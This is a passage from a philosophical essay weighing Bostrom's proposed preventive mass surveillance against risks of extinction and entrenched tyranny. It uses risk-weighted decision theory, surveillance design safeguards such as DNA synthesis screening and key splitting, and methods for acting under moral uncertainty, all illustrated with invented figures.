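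Believing more strongly in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis should make a cautious person want his remedy less only if the remedy does little to prevent extinction. If surveillance cut the chance of extinction from 89.9 to 20 per cent, and the risk of tyranny again rose from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, a risk-averse person would favour it unless tyranny was more than 300 times as bad as an ordinary future is good. Her objection is to accepting a greater risk of tyranny for a slightly better chance of survival in a world that is probably doomed anyway.

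Many people who consider themselves optimists may be closer to the 10 per cent column than they realize. If a 5 per cent risk recurs every century, the chance of surviving 45 centuries is below 10 per cent. Total utilitarians also tend to locate most of the value of the future in its best possibilities, such as a civilization that settles other planets. Suppose, with another invented figure, that only one ordinary future in a hundred becomes such a civilization, and that the rest are worth next to nothing by comparison. The average value *V* can stay the same, so the total utilitarian's limit remains 9. With *n* = 2 the limit falls to about 0.09, because surveillance now protects a less than 1 per cent chance of such a civilization. Pettigrew's conclusion also comes from numbers that put most of the future's value in an unlikely outcome.

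This assumes that tyranny is worse than extinction. Someone who thinks life under an entrenched regime would still be worth living sees extinction as the worst outcome. Surveillance makes extinction less likely and an ordinary future more likely, so in the worked example she favours it no matter how risk-averse she is.

### Maximin, precaution and diminishing returns

Maximin is the simpler rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It gives no answer here because the worst outcome, whether tyranny or extinction, is possible with or without surveillance. Maximin ignores probabilities, so a 0.1 per cent chance of tyranny counts the same as a 0.2 per cent chance. If tyranny were the worst outcome and were possible only with surveillance, maximin would rule out any system that carried even a one-in-a-trillion risk of it. Few people would accept either result as a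 guide to policy.

A very large *n* in Buchak's theory also focuses the chooser on the worst outcome, but the chooser still takes into account how likely that outcome is. In the worked example, surveillance makes tyranny more likely, so for any *D* greater than zero, the chooser rejects surveillance once *n* is large enough.

Under the precautionary principle, a serious threat can justify protective measures even before there is firm evidence of its size. Buchak argues that climate policy should follow something close to this principle. Climate change is a relatively easy case, since cutting emissions does not obviously risk a disaster of the same order. Preventive surveillance could avert an engineered pandemic but could also enable tyranny, so a government could invoke precaution either to build the system or to reject it. History does not help much in choosing between these dangers, since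 tyrannies have often arisen but none has been permanent, and humanity has never gone extinct. Anyone who appeals to precaution must therefore first decide which catastrophe to guard against.

A person can also be cautious because she values additional good things less and less, the explanation that Sheila's case excludes. Suppose an ordinary future and a tyranny would each last a million years, and a year of tyranny is as bad as an ordinary year is good. If she thinks happy years after the first 100,000 add nothing, but every year of misery counts in full, *V* shrinks to a tenth of what it was. Tyranny is then ten times as bad as an ordinary future is good, and surveillance narrowly fails in the worked example, even though she multiplies by probabilities in the ordinary way. The effect resembles putting extra weight on suffering, but only once the future is long enough for the benefits to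 level off.

This result depends on treating good and bad differently. If the badness of misery levels off at the same rate as the goodness of happiness, *D* still equals *V* and surveillance passes. The duration of the tyranny then matters less too, since a regime that lasts five times as long as a free civilization is no longer five times as bad. Many people find treating good and bad differently natural. They may think that a trillion happy lives are nearly as good as two trillion, but few would say that the suffering of a tyranny's second trillion victims hardly matters because a trillion others have already suffered.

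### Whose attitude to risk?

A surveillance system would affect billions of people, some cautious and some bold. In the worked example their disagreement makes little difference, because the break-even *D*/*V* is between 8.4 and 9 for everyone from the risk-neutral to those at Buchak's limit. If an ordinary future has only a 10 per cent chance, the break-even *D*/*V* ranges from 9 down to 0.25, so it matters a great deal whose attitude the government adopts.

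Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's own attitude to risk if she knows it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Nobody knows how future people will feel about risk, so Buchak concludes that decisions mainly affecting them should be very cautious. According to Pettigrew, she argued in a 2019 lecture that trying to avert extinction must take priority over improving people's health today, which in turn takes priority over improving the chances of a wonderful long-term future. Her caution therefore supports preventing extinction, whereas Pettigrew's supports hastening it.

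Pettigrew agrees that cautious people should count for more. He imagines eight climbers roped together in bad weather. The leader must decide whether to go on without consulting the others, and if she falls, they will all be badly hurt. Five would want to go on and three would want to go down, and Pettigrew thinks she should go down. But he finds Buchak's principle too strict, because it would forbid taking a risk on someone's behalf if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that he would object. A government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are too cautious to want them. Pettigrew therefore proposes averaging the attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious, whenever a decision could cause harm. If half the weight went to risk-neutral people and half to people with *n* = 2, the average would accept surveillance in the 10 per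 cent case as long as tyranny was less than about 3.6 times as bad as an ordinary future is good. Pettigrew doesn't say how much extra weight the cautious should get, and the answer would often depend on it.

Mogensen objects that an average of this kind does not really respect people's attitudes to risk. He gives a variant of the Allais lottery with two players who have the same cautious attitude. On every ticket, two gambles hand out the same pair of prizes, but on some tickets they swap who gets which. Both players prefer the same gamble. But a planner who applies their shared attitude to total welfare is indifferent, because the two gambles give the same total on every ticket. Mogensen thinks that to be able to justify a choice to each person, the planner has to look at each person's own prospects and then combine them.

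That method doesn't work for the future of humanity, because a person who exists in only some possible futures has no level of welfare in the others, and so has no overall prospect. This is true of nearly everyone who would live in an ordinary long future or under an entrenched tyranny. Mogensen tries ranking the possible populations by their members' prospects, on the assumption that each population exists, and then weighting the populations for risk. In his example, this gives one gamble a score of 4.56 and another 6.67, although they differ only in that the first might create one more person with a life worth living. It would be very strange to think that the possible extra person made the gamble so much worse.

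Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk*, a 2023 reply to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper, defends the view that rationality permits many attitudes to risk. According to Mogensen, Pettigrew argues that a utilitarian's theory of value does not settle which attitude to use, so she has to justify her choice of attitude to other people, but not her final decision. Mogensen answers that someone who cares only about good outcomes has no reason to justify even that choice. If Mogensen is right, total utilitarians can ignore other people's caution. Anyone who thinks that caution matters must have a further reason, such as respect for people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

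This kind of respect can still apply to people alive today, who certainly exist. If the catastrophe would come in their lifetimes, a person with *n* = 2 gets the same limit as before, with her own life in place of humanity's future. She favours surveillance unless living under the tyranny would be more than about 8.6 times as bad for her as the rest of her ordinary life would be good. She would live under the regime only for the rest of her life, so it makes no difference to her whether it lasts a century or a million years. Respect for the living therefore tends to support surveillance in the worked example, provided they don't find the tags too burdensome, but it leaves out their descendants, who would suffer most of the harm of an endless tyranny.

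Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should matter. If it seems that the leader of the climbers should go down, they think a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent explains this more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. Such a duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how cautious he is in general. They make an exception for elected representatives and legal proxies, who may have reason to defer to the people they act for. When a democratic government decides on surveillance, this exception covers its own citizens' attitudes to risk, but not those of foreigners or the unborn.

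They also point out that a decision can change how cautious people become. They imagine someone choosing whether to have a child in her turbulent twenties or her stable thirties. A child born in her twenties would face a gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A child born in her thirties would be certain of a satisfactory life, and would grow up bold. Either choice would be a mistake by the standards of the child she has, because a cautious person would reject the gamble and a bold one would take it.

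Surveillance could create the same problem. Suppose people who grew up wearing freedom tags became cautious, while unwatched people grew up neutral about risk. In the 10 per cent case, with *D* equal to *V*, the watched population would think surveillance should never have been built, and the unwatched population would think it should have been. Nobody knows whether monitoring would affect people this way, though Bostrom fears it would make them guarded, which suggests it is possible. If it did, a government that tried to follow the attitudes of the people its choice produced would be wrong by their standards whether or not it built the system.

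### Reducing the danger directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's last objection applies even if it is right to be very cautious. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work against its causes, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say include permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce the chance of such a future equally, one that makes good futures more likely is better than one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, since people will go on having children. The realistic means are wars, weapons and runaway technologies, which could leave survivors in misery.

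Suppose that, instead of introducing surveillance, a government could remove the existing 0.1 per cent risk of tyranny, making an ordinary future 0.1 percentage points more likely. With *D* equal to *V* and *n* = 2, this would gain about 0.4 per cent of *V* in the worked example, compared with about 1.5 per cent from surveillance. If an ordinary future has only a 10 per cent chance, removing the risk would gain about 0.2 per cent of *V*, while surveillance would lose about 0.01 per cent. A cautious person who expects extinction should therefore put more effort into preventing tyranny, while one who expects a good future may do better by preventing extinction.

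Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also found that Buchak's theory can count against gaining a useful ability. In their example, every civilization has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a dystopia and a 70 per cent chance of becoming a utopia, and a cautious chooser with *n* = 2 prefers extinction to that gamble. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it end a civilization on a second planet as well. By her own standards she would want to use the technology, yet she assigns a value of −15.5 to waiting and −2 to ending humanity now. Waiting introduces an intermediate outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this takes more weight away from the best outcome than from the worst.

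Building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, as Bostrom suggests, also creates the option of using it more fully later. A follower of Buchak's theory might prefer not to have that option even if the system were perfectly secure, so she needs to check that her objection comes from the danger of misuse and not from the way the theory weights outcomes.

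## Could surveillance be designed so that more moral views accept it?

Most of the verdicts so far assume a system like the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a camera and one authority runs the monitoring stations. A different design might reduce extinction risk by more (a higher *a*), add less risk of entrenched totalitarianism (a lower *b*), or make ordinary life under the system less burdensome. People who give suffering extra weight would care most about lowering *b*, and people who object on privacy grounds would care most about what officers see on an ordinary day.

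If a safeguard halved *b* in the worked example, from 0.1 to 0.05 percentage points, then with the invented units of suffering used earlier, surveillance would be acceptable to anyone who multiplies suffering by less than about 6.6, up from 4.7. A cautious chooser (*n* = 2) who thinks an ordinary future only 10 per cent likely would accept surveillance if tyranny was less than about twice as bad as an ordinary future is good, up from 0.94 times. If the safeguard also halved *a*, both gains would disappear, so a safeguard can change a verdict only if it hampers a would-be tyrant proportionally more than it hampers the police.

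### Controlling the dangerous tools

Bostrom suggests starting with narrow measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. Employers could run background checks on staff in certain biological laboratories, and inspectors could monitor the work. Governments could license amateur biologists and track key equipment. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that sell it as a service, rather than let anybody buy a synthesis machine.

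Scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, when each base pair (one letter of the genetic code) cost more than $10. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold. Members of an industry consortium now voluntarily screen an estimated 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis for dangerous sequences. Screening has to keep customers' orders secret, because they may be commercially valuable, and the list of dangerous sequences secret, because it would help attackers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that protects both.

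The manufacturer's software cuts an order into short pieces and disguises each with a random number. Separate servers apply a secret key to the pieces without being able to read them. The manufacturer removes the random number and sends the result to a database of hazards encoded with the same key. If a piece matches, the manufacturer refuses the order. The database's operator cannot read the order, and by design nobody holds a readable copy of the whole hazard list.

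Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on 67 million base pairs that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. It denied 0.41 per cent of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. Software that interprets video of people's lives could hardly raise so few false alarms. But the test did not measure how often SecureDNA would catch disguised orders, and a manufacturer can opt out unless its machines are locked to the system. An opinion piece in The Scientist, *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps its dangerous function but no longer resembles a known pathogen.

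Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe American policy as a progression of reactive steps by government and companies. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the bill would make screening compulsory for every company selling to American customers and add audits and adversarial tests. An undated summary by the American Institute of Physics lists no action on the bill since its introduction.

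Targeted controls would probably raise *a* by less than the Panopticon would, and they add almost nothing to *b*, because a list of DNA orders isn't enough to run a police state. Most people would never notice these controls. Suppose again that narrow measures achieve 0.7 of the worked example's one-point cut. If tyranny is as bad as an ordinary future is good, a total utilitarian then gains only another 0.1 per cent of *V* from the full Panopticon. She would reject it if permanent monitoring reduced people's well-being by more than about a minute's worth a day.

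Many people with rights-based views could also accept these controls, because they fall on people who chose to work with dangerous materials. A strict negative utilitarian would not accept them, because she thinks longer survival means more suffering. She would welcome only a design that made tyranny or some other source of suffering less likely.

The main weakness is that nobody can control a danger that nobody has foreseen. But Bostrom points out that a new black-ball technology might at first require equipment and skills that exist in only one type of laboratory. Vetting applicants to those laboratories could meaningfully reduce the risk for several years, giving governments time to prepare more lasting measures.

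*Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (Leong 2020) considers monitoring that would look only for threats above a certain scale. A commenter preferred a system like American gun control, which requires dealers to keep sales records for at least 20 years, and suggested that biotechnology companies keep similar records. Leong replied that such systems work decently for guns but would probably break down once one person could kill tens of thousands or millions. He has a point, because sales records are most useful for tracing a weapon after an attack.

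### Software that reports only threats

Even if monitoring has to cover everyone, it could reveal far less than the Panopticon does. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and how they can use it. A secret ballot is an old example, since everyone learns the result but nobody learns how anyone else voted.

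Ben Garfinkel, one of the paper's authors, illustrated the idea in a 2018 talk with a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. The officer can either open the bag and see everything in it or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a sniffer dog that never made mistakes, he would learn only whether there was a bomb. The owner could also hear whether the dog had barked, so the officer would find it hard to lie about his reason for searching.

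Cryptography can do something similar with records. To catch someone who robbed three banks, police have collected records of every phone call made near each bank, covering tens of thousands of people, and looked for a name on all three lists. Garfinkel describes a method published in 2014 that gives the police only the names common to all three. He believes that Estonia has used such a technique to find tax fraud without collecting companies' private accounts.

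Monitoring like this would mainly reduce the everyday harm. It would meet much of Königs's objection, which is more to officials seeing people's private lives than to machines recording them. But the bank and tax searches involve narrow questions with definite answers, and whether a man in his garage is preparing an attack is a much vaguer question. Software would often get it wrong, and each false alarm would expose an innocent person's private life to an officer. The computing is also harder. Trask and colleagues warned in 2020 that one leading technique, analysing data while they remain encrypted, needed heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks.

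People would also have to believe in the safeguards. The commenter who replied to Leong doubted that they would, however strong the guarantees, because rumours of abuse would spread and people who might be watched would behave as if they were. Garfinkel's partial answer is that in some cases an authority can prove mathematically that it is still following a procedure the public approved, without publishing details that would help people evade it.

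Such a proof covers only the program that the authority says it is running, so it cannot show that the cameras do not also send a copy of the video elsewhere. An unreadable list of hazards is useful in DNA screening because it keeps recipes from attackers, but in a system that monitored behaviour, an unreadable list of threats could secretly include organizing a strike. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic", and note that a malevolent actor could respect all the privacy rules and still use the results to manipulate people. Privacy-preserving software therefore does little to reduce *b* unless somebody trustworthy decides what counts as a threat.

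### Watching the officials

The science-fiction writer David Brin (2016) would make officials accountable to the people they watch. He praises Estonia, where the state tells citizens who has looked at their records and officials must explain why if asked. He expects the elites of large countries to acquire such databases anyway, so he thinks the useful question is who can see how those elites use them. He admits that accountability guarantees nothing by itself and calls the defence of freedom a "never-ending struggle".

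This could lower *b*, because citizens would discover small abuses before officials dared to commit large ones. It could also raise *a* if independent inspectors monitored the state's weapons laboratories, which the government might otherwise exempt. Republicans in Pettit's sense would find it attractive, since people who can demand reasons are less at the mercy of whoever runs the system. It would also appeal to people who fear suffering above all and worry about sadists in high office.

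A reader of *The Case for Tyranny* went further and proposed radical transparency for everyone, arguing that hunter-gatherers had no privacy and did not live under a tyranny. But members of a small band could all see one another about equally well, and none of them commanded a police force. If every citizen could watch every other, surveillance would do much more everyday harm to people whose neighbours disapproved of them.

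People who learn of an abuse may also be unable to stop it. A woman who learns that a police chief has read her messages needs a court, a newspaper or an election to do anything about it. A regime that controlled all three could keep sending honest notices of every search, and the notices would frighten people. Even a good government would have to delay some notices to avoid alerting real plotters, and officials could use that power to hide abuses.

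### Several keys and an expiry date

Dividing control of a surveillance system could prevent a single official from misusing it. In SecureDNA, anyone who held the secret key could eventually decode every order and the list of hazards, so Baum and colleagues split the key among several servers. In their example, any three of five servers can do the work together, and no server ever holds the whole key. The servers also regularly replace their shares of the key, so a thief would have to break into three of them between replacements. Bostrom imagines a surveillance system that similarly runs only if several independent parties give permission.

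To see how many parties should have to agree, suppose that five parties hold shares. In this invented example, each has a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot to misuse the system and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable or unwilling when a real threat appears.

| Parties that must agree | Chance that plotters can misuse the system | Chance that it fails to run when needed |
|---|---|---|
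| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five parties to agree keeps both dangers below 1 per cent, but only if the parties act independently. If there were also a 1 per cent chance that one government gained power over all five, the chance of misuse would be at least 1 per cent however many approvals were required. Rival countries would be harder for one government to control all at once, but they might refuse permission for reasons unrelated to the threat. The parties could approve changes to the rules, such as a new category of threat, rather than every alert, so officers could still respond to a familiar threat within minutes.

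Encryption would not protect people from a ruler who controls the army, because he could order factories to make tags that sent everything to him. A regime that captured the system would remove the safeguards first, and *b* is the added risk of that kind of regime. Divided control would still make the capture slower and more visible, since eight billion tags would be hard to replace in secret. That could give opponents time to act, so divided control probably lowers *b*, by an amount that depends on whether anyone could still organize resistance.

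An expiry date means that supporters of the system must win a vote to keep it, instead of opponents having to win a vote to end it. This should appeal to a total utilitarian who thinks the danger will soon pass, and to people who object to one generation imposing monitoring on the next. But a black ball stays dangerous indefinitely, and the system might not be renewed every time. If legislators voted every ten years and each vote had a 90 per cent chance of renewing the system, to use an invented figure, the chance that it ran for a century without a gap would be only 39 per cent. A patient attacker could wait for a gap. An expiry date also doesn't constrain a ruler who controls the vote.

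A system can also change gradually without anyone capturing it. The commenter on Leong's post predicted that governments would soon want to use monitoring for weapons of mass destruction against ordinary terrorism too, and that it would end up as general-purpose mass surveillance. Many voters would probably support each step, because catching murderers is good. Bostrom also expects the Panopticon to pay for itself largely by reducing ordinary crime, so a system that ignored ordinary crime would give up most of those savings. The limits that would reassure a defender of rights would make the system more expensive, so governments would always have a financial reason to relax them.

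Nielsen is more hopeful, and asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty as well as life. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet he finds that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He also thinks there should be many easy improvements, because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no effective competition. His comparison is reasonable evidence about the everyday harm of surveillance under democratic governments, but weak evidence about *b*, since no tyrant has yet controlled these organizations.

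### Protection without monitoring

Vaccines, masks and air filters would protect people without anyone watching them. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies, such as disease monitoring and better air filtration, and slowing down dangerous ones. Using lasers to enrich uranium, for example, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. Good defences would raise *a*, leave *b* almost unchanged and barely restrict people's freedom. They would also help against accidents and hostile states, which surveillance of individuals mostly misses. They should be welcome under nearly every moral view that treats human survival as good.

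Huemer replies that defence is generally "a losing game". He gives the example of a missile defence system that the Soviet Union considered during the Cold War. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviets that the United States would respond by building more missiles, because a missile cost less than the means of destroying it. The Soviets gave up the idea.

However, members of the apocalyptic residual do not have a superpower's budget, as McNamara did. If 8,000 of them spent $10,000 each, their attacks would cost $80 million altogether. Monitoring everyone would cost $1.1 trillion a year at Bostrom's price, so defences against those attacks could cost 13,000 times as much as the attacks themselves and still be cheaper than surveillance.

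The argument fails for threats that no amount of spending can defend against. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be one, and Huemer adds that people may not foresee every threat. Defences also have to be in place almost everywhere, because an attacker can choose the weakest spot. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety, because the people who pay for it get only a small share of the benefit. Governments would have to pay for most of it, as they would for the Panopticon.

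### Before or after the invention

The case for waiting is that in ten years people might know whether biology has become as dangerous as Bostrom fears, whether vaccines can keep up, and whether encrypted monitoring works on a large scale. Building the system now would add a risk of tyranny even if no black ball ever appears.

A simple model shows how useful this knowledge could be. Suppose the worked example's one-point cut in extinction risk is the average of two invented possibilities. There is a 20 per cent chance that a black ball exists and surveillance cuts the risk by five points, and an 80 per cent chance that none exists and surveillance achieves nothing. A government that waits until it knows, and builds only if necessary, has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the added risk of tyranny. But if a black ball does exist, the system arrives late and gives less protection. If tyranny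 is as bad as an ordinary future is good, waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 16 per cent of the protection. If tyranny is four times as bad, the limit is 40 per cent. People who put extra weight on suffering should therefore be willing to wait longer than total utilitarians.

Bostrom replies that a delay might eliminate all of the protection, since a danger that emerged within days would leave no time to build the system. He doubts that governments would act quickly even with a clear warning. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. International agreements take time to negotiate. One reluctant country can hold them up, and another may change its mind in the meantime.

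This is a strong argument against doing nothing until the danger is obvious, but it doesn't show that governments should build the Panopticon now. They could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and fund research on privacy-preserving monitoring without putting a camera on anybody, and these steps would shorten the delay if they later needed more surveillance. Building the whole system and leaving it on standby would shorten the delay much further, but it would also give a future tyrant most of what he needed.

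### Could anyone take it down?

Extinction and entrenched tyranny are both permanent, so irreversibility alone cannot settle which one to guard against. But the decision to build a surveillance system might remain reversible for a long time before any tyrant took the system over, which would make building it less dangerous.

Bostrom quotes Sanchez (2013), who imagines compulsory home cameras that officials use only with a warrant and scrupulously within the law for many years. Sanchez still objects that the system would be "difficult to dismantle" and too powerful if the wrong people ever came to control it. Recordings are harder to get rid of than tags. Once somebody has a copy of the data, no technical measure limits what they do with it, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. A law ordering the archive destroyed would not eliminate undisclosed copies. The agencies running the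 system would also have staff, budgets and a record of attacks they claimed to have prevented, which could make it harder to dismantle.

Designers could make the system easier to end. The tags could process video on the spot and delete it within minutes, leaving no archive. Designers could also borrow from SecureDNA, which regularly replaces its keys, and make the tags stop working unless several independent parties renewed them. The system would then shut down if enough of those parties did nothing. A ruler with his own factories could get round this too, but he would have to do so openly.

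Dismantling the system would be wise only if the danger had gone. Bostrom says that a vulnerability ends when people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage or lose the ability to make the weapon, and that otherwise the world is permanently vulnerable. If everyone knew how to make the easy bomb and nobody had found a defence against it, switching off the monitoring would be as dangerous as never having built it. A plan for ending surveillance therefore needs a serious programme of defensive research, without which the monitoring would probably never end.

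A total utilitarian values reversibility because it lowers *b* and lets people correct a serious mistake, but she would give it up for a large enough gain in safety. A suffering-focused person values it more, since a system that people can still dismantle is less likely to lead to the worst future she can imagine. Many defenders of rights would find a temporary infringement easier to justify than a permanent one. A republican has a further reason to want reversibility, because she thinks a people that could not end its own surveillance would no longer control it, and so would not be free.

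## What should someone do who is unsure which moral view is right?

The verdicts so far assume that a person is sure of her moral view, but few people are. Someone might find total utilitarianism most persuasive, think the case for rights is nearly as strong, and suspect that both neglect suffering. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and it can remain even when someone knows all the relevant facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government that must decide on a carbon tax. It knows exactly what the tax would do, but not how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now.

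Catholic theologians debated similar problems from the sixteenth century, but modern philosophers came to the subject late. MacAskill and colleagues counted only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length before theirs.

To compare the methods philosophers have proposed, suppose a minister must choose between universal surveillance modeled on the High-tech Panopticon, targeted measures such as compulsory screening of DNA orders, and the status quo. The table shows her credence in each moral view (how confident she is that it is correct) and how each policy scores on that view. All the numbers are invented.

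| | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Rights-based | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 40% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Universal surveillance | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Targeted measures | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Status quo | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

On each view, the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 10. The suffering-focused view here is moderate, because a strict negative utilitarian would reject even targeted measures.

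### Acting on the likeliest view

The simplest method, which its defenders call My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever view one finds most credible. The minister finds total utilitarianism most credible, so she builds universal surveillance.

*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this method leads to consistent choices over time and never requires comparing how much is at stake on different theories. It also argues that the method's main rivals either need such comparisons or expose people to a moral version of a "money pump", a series of choices that each look reasonable but together leave the chooser worse off.

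Choosing whichever option has most of a person's credence behind it can produce cyclical preferences. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among three moral views, which rank policies A, B and C in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. She then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two thirds to one third. Starting with C, she would pay a little each time to switch to B, then to A, then back to C. The minister avoids this problem because targeted measures beat each of the other policies in a head-to-head comparison.

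However, following her favourite theory has an odd result. She is 60 per cent confident that targeted measures are best, and even a total utilitarian thinks they are nearly as good as universal surveillance. She still chooses a policy that is the worst option on two of her four views.

Her choice also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose her 40 per cent credence in total utilitarianism is split evenly between a version that counts only people and one that also counts animals. Both versions recommend universal surveillance, but her favourite theory is now the rights-based view, at 30 per cent, so she chooses targeted measures. She could equally merge the risk-averse view with total utilitarianism, since both add up happiness and differ only in how they treat risk. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, consider this a strong objection to following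 one's favourite theory. They note that the rule Gustafsson and Torpman have proposed for telling theories apart has problems of its own.

She can avoid the counting problem by choosing the policy that is most likely to be permissible, which Newberry and Ord call My Favourite Option. If each view permits only the policy it scores highest, targeted measures win by 60 per cent to 40, however she divides up the theories. But this method still ignores how much is at stake. Suppose a voter is 51 per cent confident in a theory that requires her to support a policy because it is slightly better than the alternative, and 49 per cent confident in a theory that forbids her to support it because it is enormously worse. She supports the policy whether she follows her favourite theory or her favourite option. Most people would think that being two points more confident in one theory is a poor reason to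 risk doing something terrible.

### Adding up the scores

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, a method that takes stakes into account. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Under this method, a person multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each moral theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. The method treats moral doubt the way expected utility theory treats doubt about facts.

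| Policy | Calculation | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Universal surveillance | 0.4 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.15 × 4 | 4.6 |
| Targeted measures | 0.4 × 8 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 | 9.2 |
| Status quo | 0.4 × 0 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.15 × 0 | 2.55 |

Targeted measures score highest by a wide margin. But the calculation assumes that the ten points between the best and worst options represent the same amount of moral importance on every view. Making theories comparable in this way is called normalisation, and its purpose is to give each theory equal influence per unit of credence.

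Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer to equalise theories by giving their scores the same variance, which measures how widely each theory's scores are spread around their average. Doing so changes almost nothing here, because the four sets of scores already have nearly the same variance.

The choice of options to normalise over matters more. Suppose an adviser proposes imprisoning everyone who shows weak signs of being dangerous. This option scores −90 on the old scale under the rights-based view, and falls between the existing best and worst options under the other views, so only the rights-based scores need rescaling. Rescaled to run from 0 to 10, they become 9 for universal surveillance, 10 for targeted measures and 9.6 for the status quo. Adding an option that nobody would adopt therefore raises the expected choiceworthiness of universal surveillance from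 4.6 to 7.3.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) suggests fixing this by normalising only over options that no other option beats on every view. That removes mass imprisonment but also the status quo, since targeted measures are better than either on every view. With two policies left, each view gives 10 to one and 0 to the other, and targeted measures win by 6 to 4. The result again depends only on how much credence the minister has in the views favouring each policy, and ignores the fact that a total utilitarian finds the two policies almost equally good.

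### When one view has far more at stake

A total utilitarian may object that normalisation treats their view unfairly. They may argue that the choice affects everybody who will ever live, so giving it the same ten points as a dispute about privacy ignores most of what is at stake.

If the gap between best and worst is *k* times as important on the total utilitarian view as on the others, universal surveillance has an expected choiceworthiness of 4*k* + 0.6 and targeted measures have 3.2*k* + 6. Universal surveillance therefore has the higher expected choiceworthiness only if *k* is more than 6.75.

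A view that counts future people could easily clear that bar. Huemer's figure of 100 trillion future people is 12,500 times the number now alive. If the stakes were also 12,500 times as high under total utilitarianism as under the other three views, the minister would choose universal surveillance even with 1 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and the rest divided among the other views in the same proportions as before, because the bar at that credence is about 446. She would choose targeted measures only if she were more than 99.96 per cent confident that total utilitarianism was false.

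Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, study this effect among theories of population ethics, which concerns actions that change who will come into existence. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value pushes people towards the options that are best on the Total and Critical Level views, even if they have little credence in either. (On a Critical Level view, an extra person improves the world only if her well-being is above a fixed level.) Anyone who applies this approach to extinction will therefore tend to act as a total utilitarian would, whatever else she believes.

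For surveillance, this result requires total utilitarianism to be the only view with enormous stakes, and it may not be. A suffering-focused view that cares about every future victim of an endless tyranny has enormous stakes too. If the minister multiplies both views' scores by *k*, universal surveillance has 4*k* + 0.6 and targeted measures have 4.7*k* + 4.5, so targeted measures win however large *k* is. The total utilitarian's protest therefore succeeds only if there is a reason to enlarge his stakes but not those of the suffering-focused view.

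Many philosophers would call a minister "fanatical" if a view she thinks is almost certainly false decided her policy. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a woman who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She reads that there are about 10¹⁹ of them and devotes her life to relieving their suffering, because even her tiny credence in their sentience, multiplied by their number, gives this work more expected value than anything else she could do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not certain that she is making a mistake. Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's finding that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless in this way, be too timid to accept a tiny extra risk for an arbitrarily large gain, or have circular preferences like those in the money pump.

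### Views that resist scoring

Some moral views do not rate options numerically. On the view that people have an absolute right not to be monitored without cause, universal surveillance is forbidden, and it makes no sense to ask how many points worse it is than the status quo. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, contrast this kind of absolutism, which sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, with a form of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. Many philosophers doubt that the two can be compared on a common scale.

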